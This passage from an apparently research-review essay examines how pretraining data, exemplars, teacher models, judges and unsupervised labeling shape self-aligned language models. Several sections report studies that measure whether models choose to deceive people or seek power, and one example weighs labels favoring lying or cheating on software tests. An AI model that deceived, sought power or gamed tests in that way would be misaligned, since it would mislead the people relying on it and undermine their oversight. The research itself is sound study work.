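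The effect of filtering is less certain. The drop from 44.7% to 30.9% suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's choices worse. If so, uncounted pretraining text can make a developer's job harder as well as easier. But the baseline model also favored answers because of their position more than the other models did. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the baseline's 44.7% may reflect that habit rather than what the model learned about how an AI behaves. The researchers also could not afford to repeat their runs, so they do not know how much the scores would vary by chance.

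The large effect of the aligned documents depends on how closely they match the test. Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of fiction with kind and steadfast AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The fiction had a much smaller effect than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents used in midtraining. A base model trained on scattered remarks about AI from the web has seen far fewer than 2,800 documents on each test question.

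The study also provides more evidence about text that discusses AI than about text that chatbots wrote. The blocked terms would probably catch a page on which ChatGPT calls itself a language model, but not a recipe it wrote. The models only had to choose between two prewritten actions, so Tice and colleagues did not test whether the added text taught a base model to answer questions or decline dangerous requests as an assistant would.

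### How late the text can come

Tice and colleagues conclude that changing the data only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, gives most of the benefit of changing it throughout. This understates the result for base models, where adding documents only in midtraining lowered the misalignment rate more than adding them throughout, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

After post-training, the midtraining documents gave 81% of the improvement from documents added throughout when the prompt included the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 49% when it didn't. The 1 billion extra tokens at the end, half of them synthetic, gave at least 90% with or without the instruction.

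A developer can therefore change a base model's behavior considerably by adding a small amount of text at the end of pretraining. Suppose a team downloads the model with the 0.9% rate without knowing about the added documents. It writes 16 principles, has the model generate answers that follow them, fine-tunes the model on those answers and reports very little misalignment. The team would be right that it wrote only 16 principles, but they could have contributed almost nothing to the result. In this case, testing the base model before fine-tuning would show that its rate was already low.

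Testing the base model is not always enough, however, because its score may poorly predict the effect of further training. Before post-training, the model with aligned documents in midtraining had a lower rate than the model with aligned documents throughout (6.0% against 9.2%). After identical post-training, its rate was much higher (24.2% against 13.2%). The model with misaligned documents throughout was worse than the baseline before post-training but better afterward. For these models, it would be misleading to subtract the base model's score from the final score and credit the difference to the principles.

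How a model responds to an instruction can depend on its earlier training. When the researchers added the sentence "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt, the misalignment rate rose from 34.9% to 41.0% for the post-trained baseline, but only from 30.8% to 31.4% for the filtered model. For Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained differently, it fell from 44.1% to 29.6%. Principles and exemplars in self-alignment also usually address the model as an AI assistant. They rely on what the base model has already learned about how AI assistants behave, so the same 16 lines may work well on one base model and poorly on another.

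Self-alignment may be especially sensitive to the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues' post-training used conversations from outside the model, and it reduced the differences between base models without eliminating them. In a method like Dromedary's, the base model writes the answers it is then trained on. If its pretraining text inclined it toward certain choices, its answers will probably reflect them, and fine-tuning will reinforce them. Tice and colleagues have released their models, but nobody has tested this by running self-alignment on them.

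### A model trained on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a capable base model with no chatbots in its training data. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. LLaMA's training data also predate ChatGPT, but they include web forums, help pages and decades of writing about AI, all of which are absent from talkie's data except for anything the filters missed.

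The team also trained what it calls a modern twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on web text from FineWeb. According to talkie's page for the twin, it is meant to allow controlled comparisons between old and modern text. FineWeb's later crawls contain a growing number of phrases typical of ChatGPT, so the twin was probably trained on some chatbot text.

Levine and colleagues made talkie conversational by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses drawn from old reference works with a regular structure. These were etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias, dictionaries, and collections of poems and fables. An etiquette manual, for example, supplies advice for a social situation, and a cookbook supplies a recipe for a named dish. They avoided ready-made instruction data because it would have taught talkie modern facts and modern expectations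 of a chatbot. As with Humpback, people had written the answers long before anyone thought of using them as training data.

The next stage used AI feedback. The researchers generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document or answering a direct question, and talkie wrote responses to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and the researchers used its judgments to train talkie with direct preference optimization. On prompts held out from training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Because the same model judged responses in both training and testing, some of the gain may come from talkie matching Claude's preferences rather than following instructions better.

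Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with talkie, and the researchers fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them to smooth out its remaining faults. Levine and colleagues describe the result as a conversation partner made without "modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". They used no existing datasets of either kind, but a modern chatbot wrote one side of the conversations in this last stage. In a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, the software developer Willison (2026) considers the base model free of modern copyrighted text but writes that the chat model "isn't entirely pure".

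The researchers acknowledge this influence and report that, after reinforcement learning, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists typical of web articles and chatbots. Old books also contain lists, so the model could already produce them. Presumably Claude rated responses organized as lists higher, and training made them more common. If so, a proprietary model influenced the new model's style through preferences alone, since the conversations with Claude came only in the next stage.

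Other measurements suggest that the later 13-billion-parameter version did not simply become a modern chatbot. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, post-training barely changed the model's score for "human authenticity" (32.6 before, 32.1 after) and raised its score for "date fidelity" from 54.4 to 87.7.

Post-training also helped talkie use what it had learned from old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked it about historical events and had a Gemini model mark the answers. For events before 1931, the base version gave the right year and correct details 2.9% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 34.5% of the time. For later events, both scored 0.0%. If Claude had taught talkie many facts, some would probably have been about events after 1930, so it is more likely that the base model had already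 learned about the earlier events but could not reliably answer questions about them.

### Why talkie is not a clean test

Comparing talkie with its twin doesn't isolate what a base model gets from chatbots, because the two differ in much more than that. The training text for talkie lacks nearly everything written about computers, modern science and daily life since 1930. It also lacks the web's enormous supply of questions with answers, most of which people wrote.

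The quality of the text differs too. All of talkie's text came from printed pages, and the software that transcribes scans makes many errors in old type. In the team's experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies people had typed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions nobody could have answered in 1930 closes only about half the gap. If a self-alignment method failed on talkie, the cause might be transcription errors rather than the absence of chatbot text.

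Some later text also got past the filters. The 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The larger one has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is a serious flaw for tests of whether a model can predict the future, but it matters much less here, because a model cannot learn how ChatGPT talks from a stray page written in the 1940s.

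The most important gap is the lack of a comparison after post-training. The list of official talkie models includes a conversational version of the model trained on old text, but only a base version of its twin. Without a twin that went through the same post-training, nobody can say how much of talkie's conversational ability depended on its pretraining text and how much came from Claude.

Levine and colleagues hope to use their old-text base models as judges, which would let a model trained without chatbot text supply its own feedback, but they have not reported doing so. N8Programs's *talkie-box* offers another conversational version of the base model, but it too learned from responses that Claude preferred. Levine's team planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. There was no sign of it by early December, and *Chronologic*, which appeared in September,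 still tested the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Teaching an old-text model with old answers

Luo and colleagues came closer to self-alignment without a chatbot. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They wanted to keep modern language out of post-training as well, so every answer had to come from a document of that period. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in its source document, except for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

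They first assembled 1,000 such answers. Claude Opus wrote an instruction to fit each one, and people checked the results for anachronisms. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of TypewriterLM on these examples to write an instruction for a given answer, and used it to write instructions for a much larger collection of historical answers. A judge model removed incoherent pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the remaining 287,860.

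The resulting assistant followed instructions about as well as post-trained talkie on three of four measures, in a test limited to requests that make sense for a historical model. A version trained on only the original 1,000 examples and 30 longer dialogues did significantly worse than talkie on all four. That smaller dataset was still enough for the version to win 46.5% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o-mini, against GPT-1900, a smaller historical model that had learned from answers written freely by modern models.

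This is fairly good evidence that a base model can learn to follow simple instructions without reading chatbot answers at any stage. The training data still includes supervision from people, who wrote the answers, and from a proprietary model, which wrote the 1,000 instructions. A model also chose which pairs to keep. Luo and colleagues did not test whether TypewriterLM declines harmful requests or admits what it does not know, the habits that self-alignment principles mostly try to teach. TypewriterLM is also weak, scoring 36.1% on a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 65.9% for a modern base model with 4 billion parameters.

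### Giving every base model the same training

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how researchers who cannot retrain base models can still compare existing ones fairly. The paper studies ordinary benchmarks, but research on self-alignment faces the same problem. Newer base models do better, but their developers often include instruction data or practice questions in pretraining, so a high score may reflect practice more than general ability.

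They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted the equation A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r. Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Models start to do better than guessing when log C passes c, and α is the rate at which they then improve. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones pretrained with the same computation.

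The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a lot with the practice and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

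This alone would leave room for other explanations, since old and new models differ in many ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the advantage using only older models, fine-tuning one copy of each on the practice data. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the advantage of newer models. When both groups then received further practice, the difference almost disappeared.

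They also checked whether newer models had memorized test questions. The usual way to score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, is to check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably learned how to handle multiple-choice questions.

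Something similar could happen with an assistant's behavior. A newer base model may respond well to a few principles because it was already trained on the form of a helpful answer or a polite refusal, without being any better at judging what is helpful or harmful. The study included Qwen 1.5, whose base version already refused many harmful requests. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 clearly outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but afterwards the three families performed about equally.

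Tice and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their models still differed after identical post-training. This is probably because the safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, while the test concerned an AI that might deceive people or seek power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead chose practice data for the task they were testing. Giving models the same training removes a head start only if there is enough training and it teaches the relevant skill.

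### Testing a self-alignment method

No published study appears to have removed chatbot transcripts from a pretraining corpus and then run self-alignment on the resulting model. Existing experiments suggest how to do this, or how to run a cheaper experiment that would be nearly as informative.

Giving every base model the same fine-tuning would not work without a change, because a hundred thousand demonstrations of good answers would turn any of them into an assistant and the principles would make no difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also took old models and gave half of them the suspected advantage, which is the more useful part of their design.

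A team could start with LLaMA, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and continue the pretraining of two copies. One copy would train on a billion tokens of ordinary text, and the other on the same text with half of it replaced by chatbot transcripts. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this amount could be enough to change a model's behavior. The team would then run the same self-alignment method on both copies, with and without the method's principles.

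S(t, p) is the final score, where t is 1 if the pretraining data includes the transcripts, p is 1 if the method uses the principles, and each is 0 otherwise. The principles add S(0, 1) − S(0, 0) to the score of a model pretrained without the transcripts, and S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) to the score of a model pretrained with them. If the first difference were small and the second large, it would mean that the principles mainly bring out behavior the model learned from the transcripts. If S(0, 1) were as high as S(1, 1), the method would not need the transcripts. A paper that starts from a recent base model and reports only the final assistant's score gives only S(1, 1), which is compatible with either result.

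Researchers could run a rougher version of the test with Talkie and its twin, since anyone can download both base models. A third model, trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release, would help separate the influence of chatbots from that of the modern web. In either version, each model would have to judge its own answers, because using Claude as the judge could train both models in the habits that the experiment tried to keep out of one.

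## Experiments that change the prompts, examples, teachers or labels

Changing an example or a set of labels costs far less than pretraining a new base model, so researchers have run more experiments of this kind. They keep the base model fixed, change one input to the alignment method and measure the difference. The result shows how much the method depends on that input, but not how much it depends on what the base model learned in pretraining.

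### Three exemplars instead of fine-tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how much of an assistant's behavior its base model already has. They had an assistant answer a query by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

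Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 queries. The chat version's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these set a tone or signaled caution, such as "However", "cannot", "Thank" and the start of "Remember". They conclude that alignment training mostly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

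The percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because the base model was always continuing text that the assistant had begun. Once an answer starts with "I cannot", almost any model will continue with a refusal. The two models also differed most in the first few tokens, which determine whether the assistant complies. A small share of tokens can therefore determine most of the behavior that developers care about.

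If a few tokens have so much influence, a prompt might be able to supply them. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds 1,011 tokens before each query, consisting of a system prompt (general instructions to the assistant) and three examples. The researchers adapted the system prompt from LLaMA-2-Chat's and modeled the examples' style on ChatGPT's. In one example, the assistant declines to suggest ways of torturing a friend who stole money. The other two concern police interrogation and renewable energy.

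GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query in a simple template | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Plainly written exemplars | 3.18 | – | – |
| Exemplars most similar to the query, from a pool of 800,000 | 3.72 | – | – |
| URIAL with one exemplar | – | – | 4.62 |
| URIAL with three exemplars | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
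| URIAL with eight exemplars | 4.37 | 4.62 | – |
| Developer's own assistant | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Three fixed exemplars in a polished style did better than relevant ones chosen from 800,000, although the system prompt may explain some of the difference. When Lin and colleagues replaced all three exemplars, Mistral's average moved only from 4.63 to 4.64. This shows that the exemplars' topics hardly matter, but it doesn't show that any three exemplars would work, because Lin and colleagues chose both sets themselves.

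The system prompt seems to have been important for safety. Llama 2 70B scored 1.50 for safety with the simple template and 4.88 with the system prompt and one exemplar, the one about renewable energy, which contains no harmful request. The model most likely declined harmful requests because a few sentences in the system prompt told it to be safe and allowed it to refuse, and because it had learned from pretraining what being safe meant.

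### How much the choice of exemplars matters

A year later, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models and found less impressive results. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, URIAL still brought Llama 2 70B close to Meta's own assistant, with 7.11 against 7.20. But it scored 6.40 with Llama 3 70B, against 8.74 for the official assistant, and 6.50 with the base version of GPT-4, against 8.99. URIAL's ability to match the official assistants of 2023 therefore depended partly on how good those assistants were.

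Much of the gap came from follow-up questions, which URIAL's examples don't contain. When the researchers added a second exchange to each example, with answers written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent effect came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With these settings and no exemplars, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A base model's score depends heavily on such settings, while a fine-tuned assistant's hardly does. The settings contain no human examples and wouldn't be included in a count of annotations, but someone has to find ones that work.

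To see what the model takes from an exemplar, the researchers then scrambled the three that URIAL uses. These are the scores on opening questions:

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Queries without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without queries | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The same answers attached to the wrong queries | 5.04 | 5.69 |
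| Answers from a different kind of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct queries and answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone had nearly the full effect, so exemplars mainly show a model how an answer should look. Badly matched exemplars were worse than none. Each of these prompts has at most three exemplars, so they look alike if a paper reports only the count, but their scores differ by up to 3.2 points.

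A better choice of exemplars also helped. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth exemplar, graded each resulting prompt on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo, and kept the best. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, while a fifth and sixth exemplar added only another 0.20. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so choosing the fourth exemplar took at least 8,000 graded answers. A paper could correctly report that its final prompt contains four exemplars without mentioning this search. Some of the gain did not carry over to AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark, where the added exemplar raised Llama's win rate from 7.28% to 8.61% but lowered Mistral's from 8.22% to 7.53%.

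Removing URIAL's written rules had little effect on Mistral 7B v0.2's MT-Bench scores for opening or follow-up questions, with any number of examples from zero to three. MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests, while the rules mostly concern honesty and harm, so this result is compatible with the large effect the system prompt seems to have had on safety.

One exemplar in a prompt can also help a model as much as many training examples. On opening questions, Llama 3.1 8B did as well with 20 to 30 exemplars in its prompt as after fine-tuning on 2,000 or more examples from the same dataset, though fine-tuning was better for follow-up questions. The SALMON paper compares one method's six exemplars with another's thousands of demonstrations, which treats an exemplar and a demonstration as equal when one exemplar can help as much as about 100 demonstrations.

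### Stronger teachers and stronger critics

Many open assistants from 2023 learned from two proprietary models. A teacher, usually GPT-3.5, wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a critic, usually GPT-4, gave the preference labels for reinforcement learning. The assistants improved a great deal in the second stage, and developers credited AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the assistants improved because the critic was a better model than the teacher.

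The researchers used about 46,000 queries from ShareGPT to train several base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the two-stage version, they fine-tuned each base model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the queries. For the other 90%, the critic compared an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained the fine-tuned model on the resulting preference labels with direct preference optimization. In the simple version, they only fine-tuned the base model on a teacher's answers to all the queries. The critic also graded the final assistants by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

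With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as the critic, the two-stage version usually had a win rate at least 10 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. This is the gain earlier projects had reported. The researchers then dropped the feedback stage and fine-tuned on answers written by the critic. For every base model, these assistants did at least as well as the two-stage ones. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

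This is strong evidence because the grading favored AI feedback. The same model, with the same instructions, labeled the training data and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the feedback stage is limited by what the student can already write. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the student's typical action ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Imitating the teacher worked better because even a critic with perfect judgment could only choose among the student's mediocre attempts.

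The choice of base model also affected the win rate more than which model's answers the critic had compared. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on labels for its own answers and 47.6% after training on labels for Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with labels for its own answers and 68.5% with labels for Llama's.

People wrote none of the labels in these runs, so a count of human annotations could not distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. Yet the choice between the two models explained nearly all of a gain that developers had credited to a training method. A self-alignment method that brings in outside judgments late could have the same problem. For example, some of Dromedary-2's improvement during reinforcement learning may have come from information in its borrowed preference pairs that the self-aligned model lacked.

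Sharma and colleagues did not test a model that judges its own answers, and they warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one, so human preferences can add something that demonstrations lack. A separate critic is not always necessary. Self-Rewarding Language Models improved by learning from their own scores, after training on judgments that agreed with human rankings.

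Later work gave mixed support to the advice to use the strongest teacher. The title of *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) states its main finding. But in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) had two assistants answer the same queries and fine-tuned four base models on each set of answers. All four scored higher with answers from Llama 3.1 405B than with those from the weaker Gemma 2 27B, by 0.18 to 1.05 points on MT-Bench. A developer evidently has to try several teachers to find the best one for a given base model, and annotation counts omit that search too.

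### Human-written and model-written prompts

Ma and colleagues tested whether assistants still need queries from people. They took 453,889 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public record of chatbot conversations, and had open models answer them. They compared the resulting datasets with Magpie's, in which an assistant generates both the queries and the answers. In two of the comparisons, the datasets were the same size and the same model had written the answers, so the queries were the main difference. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B.

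| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | MT-Bench with model-written queries | MT-Bench with human-written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Replacing human queries with generated ones therefore lowered the score by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Selection may explain part of this loss, because the researchers kept only the best-scoring examples from their own larger dataset, about one in nine for the smaller comparison. Changing the answers had a much larger effect. When Ma and colleagues trained the same base model on the LMSYS queries, it scored 4.15 with the best of the chatbots' original answers from 2023 and 6.82 with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B.

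With larger datasets of unequal size, three of four base models did better with human queries than with Magpie's. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which scored 6.49 with human queries and 6.85 with Magpie's. OLMo did better with human queries on opening questions, so the exception probably arose because the Magpie data in this comparison included follow-up questions and the human data did not.

Other studies found that generated prompts were better. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) compared 20,000 prompts from each of several sources. Its generated prompts led to better-aligned models than manually collected prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the generated prompts, each of which was built around randomly sampled keywords. But the prompt generator had been trained on some of the UltraFeedback prompts.

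Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, also started from human prompts. They gave a model two examples at a time from about 4,000 real user queries and asked it to identify what the two had in common, plan a similar query and write it. An assistant trained on 5,000 of the generated queries did better on two benchmarks than one trained on human queries. A reward model helped choose both sets. It kept one in 32 of the generated queries, while the filtered human set contained one in five of the originals, so stricter selection may explain some of the advantage. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had also already been trained as an assistant.

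Differences in how the methods used human queries may explain these results. Magpie, which generates queries without human examples, did worse than human queries, while the two methods that did better had first learned from human queries. A few thousand real queries may therefore be enough to replace a much larger pool, as long as a model can expand them and the results are filtered. If so, Dromedary-2's 150,000 mostly human-written queries would have been helpful but not strictly necessary. However, none of the three studies shows whether generated queries can replace those of crowdworkers who try to provoke harmful answers, because Ma and colleagues removed toxic conversations before they began and the other two studies measured general helpfulness.

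### Labels without people

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, a procedure in which a base model labels a dataset without learning from answers supplied by humans or another model. Each item is a claim that the model marks true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B".

The procedure looks for labels that make sense together. For a labeled dataset D, it computes the score

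U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items) − I(D).

Here P is the probability that the base model gives to label yᵢ of item xᵢ after reading the other items with their labels. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search for a high score works as follows:

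1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, favoring unlabeled ones that have a logical connection to items already labeled.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable in light of the others, and fix any new contradictions.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls over time.
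5. Repeat from step 2, then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

Accepting some bad changes keeps the search from getting stuck with its early mistakes. With the published settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 with a probability of 82% at the start and about 21% after 1,000 steps.

Consistency alone cannot determine which answers are good. Suppose a model must judge whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. Labels that favor honesty and correct code are consistent, but so are labels that favor lying and cheating. The procedure chooses the labels that favor honesty and correct code because the base model learned from its pretraining text to assign them a higher probability.

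The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. The reference labels are correct answers, except for the comparisons of assistants' answers, where they are crowdworkers' choices.

| Task | Reference labels (%) | The model's own labels (%) | Labels from GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Judging truthfulness | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
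| Comparing assistants' answers | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The researchers chose the last task because models are much better at it than people. On 100 test pairs, five annotators averaged 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, while the model reached 80% without their help. This supports the hope that a model can learn a task people cannot label well. The researchers could check the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, but the tasks that motivate this work would have no known answers to check against.

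The team also built a task that the procedure could not solve. They decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. As they expected, the model did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or in its concept of a good poem pointed to this preference. A few labeled examples could have conveyed it. Human labels therefore remain necessary wherever developers want something that the base model would not predict, and an organization's policies often include such preferences.

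The successful runs also used some human input. People supplied the items, described the task in a sentence and wrote the rule about contradictions. For comparisons of assistants' answers, this one line of logic replaced thousands of labels. Without it, the procedure almost always settled on a useless result, such as giving every item the same label.

Human labels still had an advantage with a stronger model and better labels. The researchers trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet's base version on 5,000 comparisons. The model trained on production-grade human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on the base model's own labels. On two difficult sets of chat and math questions, the human-label version reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. The base model's own labels did better when human labels were scarce, with 5,000 of them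 beating 512 human labels by 6%. The researchers still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### Less convenient datasets

The datasets in these experiments suited the method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that real tasks beyond human ability would be harder in three ways, and they built datasets to test each one. They used a procedure that needs less compute in place of Internal Coherence Maximization. It relabels a dataset repeatedly, with the model's previous labels as examples, and earlier work had found it about as accurate. They also tested several methods that look for truth in a model's activations.

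A method may pick up on a feature that stands out more than the truth. The researchers gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. In another test, the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. The labels would have looked coherent, and a developer without the right answers would have had no reason to doubt them.

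Another difficulty is that examples of the important category may be rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly installed malicious software. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method without labels scored above 0.75. But with Llama 3.1 70B, a method scored 0.87 using only a small set of human labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, a topic unrelated to the task. This method was unreliable, though, and scored 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

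The last difficulty is that some questions have no answer the model could know. The researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle. They measured this with ½Var(G) / Var(X), where G is the set of scores for the math solutions and X is an equal mixture of both sets. The result is close to 100% if only the math scores vary, and 50% if the two sets have identical distributions. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, although some were good at telling correct math from incorrect.

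Combining several methods, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped in some cases but fixed none of the three problems reliably. Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have been overoptimistic. Their conclusion is fair for the general approach but less certain for Internal Coherence Maximization, because they tested a substitute and did not fine-tune any model on the labels. They also acknowledge that some of their datasets were artificial. But the sun poems had already shown that the original procedure follows the base model's representation of a task, and a misleading remark from a professor can change that representation.

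### Replaceable, decisive and untested inputs

Bulk preference labels and queries look like the most replaceable inputs in these experiments, at least for ordinary requests to a capable base model. So the reductions in these inputs that self-alignment papers report are plausible even where the papers did not test them. A developer would still want some real queries to start from, and some human labels to catch cases where the model consistently applies the wrong idea.

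A stated count of human data records most of the decisive inputs as a single item each or leaves them out. These inputs are the style of the exemplars' answers, the choice of teacher and a rule against contradictions. They take little time to write down, but finding a good version can take thousands of graded answers or several training runs. A low count can therefore correctly reflect how little people wrote and still be a poor measure of how much judgment they used.

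The effect of principles on safety is less well tested. Removing URIAL's rules made no clear difference to ordinary requests, while shortening SIGMA's spec made SIGMA less effective against misalignment. Sun and colleagues did not remove any of Dromedary's 16 principles to see which mattered. No experiment here measures the effect of the revisions developers make after reading a model's answers. Such an experiment would need two teams with the same starting materials, and only one team could look at the outputs before the final run.

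Changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of inputs that substitute for each other. A model may decline a dangerous request because a principle calls for it, an exemplar shows a refusal, or its pretraining text contains many refusals. Removing any one of these might change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that none of them was needed.

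## Evaluation with GPT-4 and other models as judges

Sun and colleagues present Dromedary as a way to align a model without relying on assistants such as ChatGPT or GPT-4. Most of their evidence that Dromedary is a good chatbot, however, comes from GPT-4's grades. This is consistent with their claim, which is only about training. But it means that their claim that a few hundred lines can replace tens of thousands of annotations depends on how reliable those grades are.

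### How a model grades answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the two usual methods. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a query with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score, up to 10 on MT-Bench. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, or 190 for 20 models, while single-answer grading takes 20 grades. But single grades can miss small differences between answers, and they are more likely to shift when the judge model changes.

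Zheng and colleagues expected strong models to judge well partly because developers often train them with RLHF, which brings them closer to human preferences. GPT-4's value as a judge therefore comes partly from the kind of human supervision that self-alignment is meant to avoid. Whether any of that supervision reaches the graded model depends on when the grading happens.

Grades given to a finished model affect only how much confidence readers should have in the result. But when developers use grades to choose between versions before release, the judge becomes a source of supervision. Claude 2 had this role in Self-Rewarding Language Models, as did GPT-4 Turbo in Zhao and colleagues' search for a fourth exemplar.

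It is unclear whether GPT-4 helped choose the released Dromedary-2 model, because Sun and colleagues do not name the measure by which they judged 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning to be best. GPT-4 did help if they compared results on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores, but not if they used tests with known answers or read the outputs themselves.

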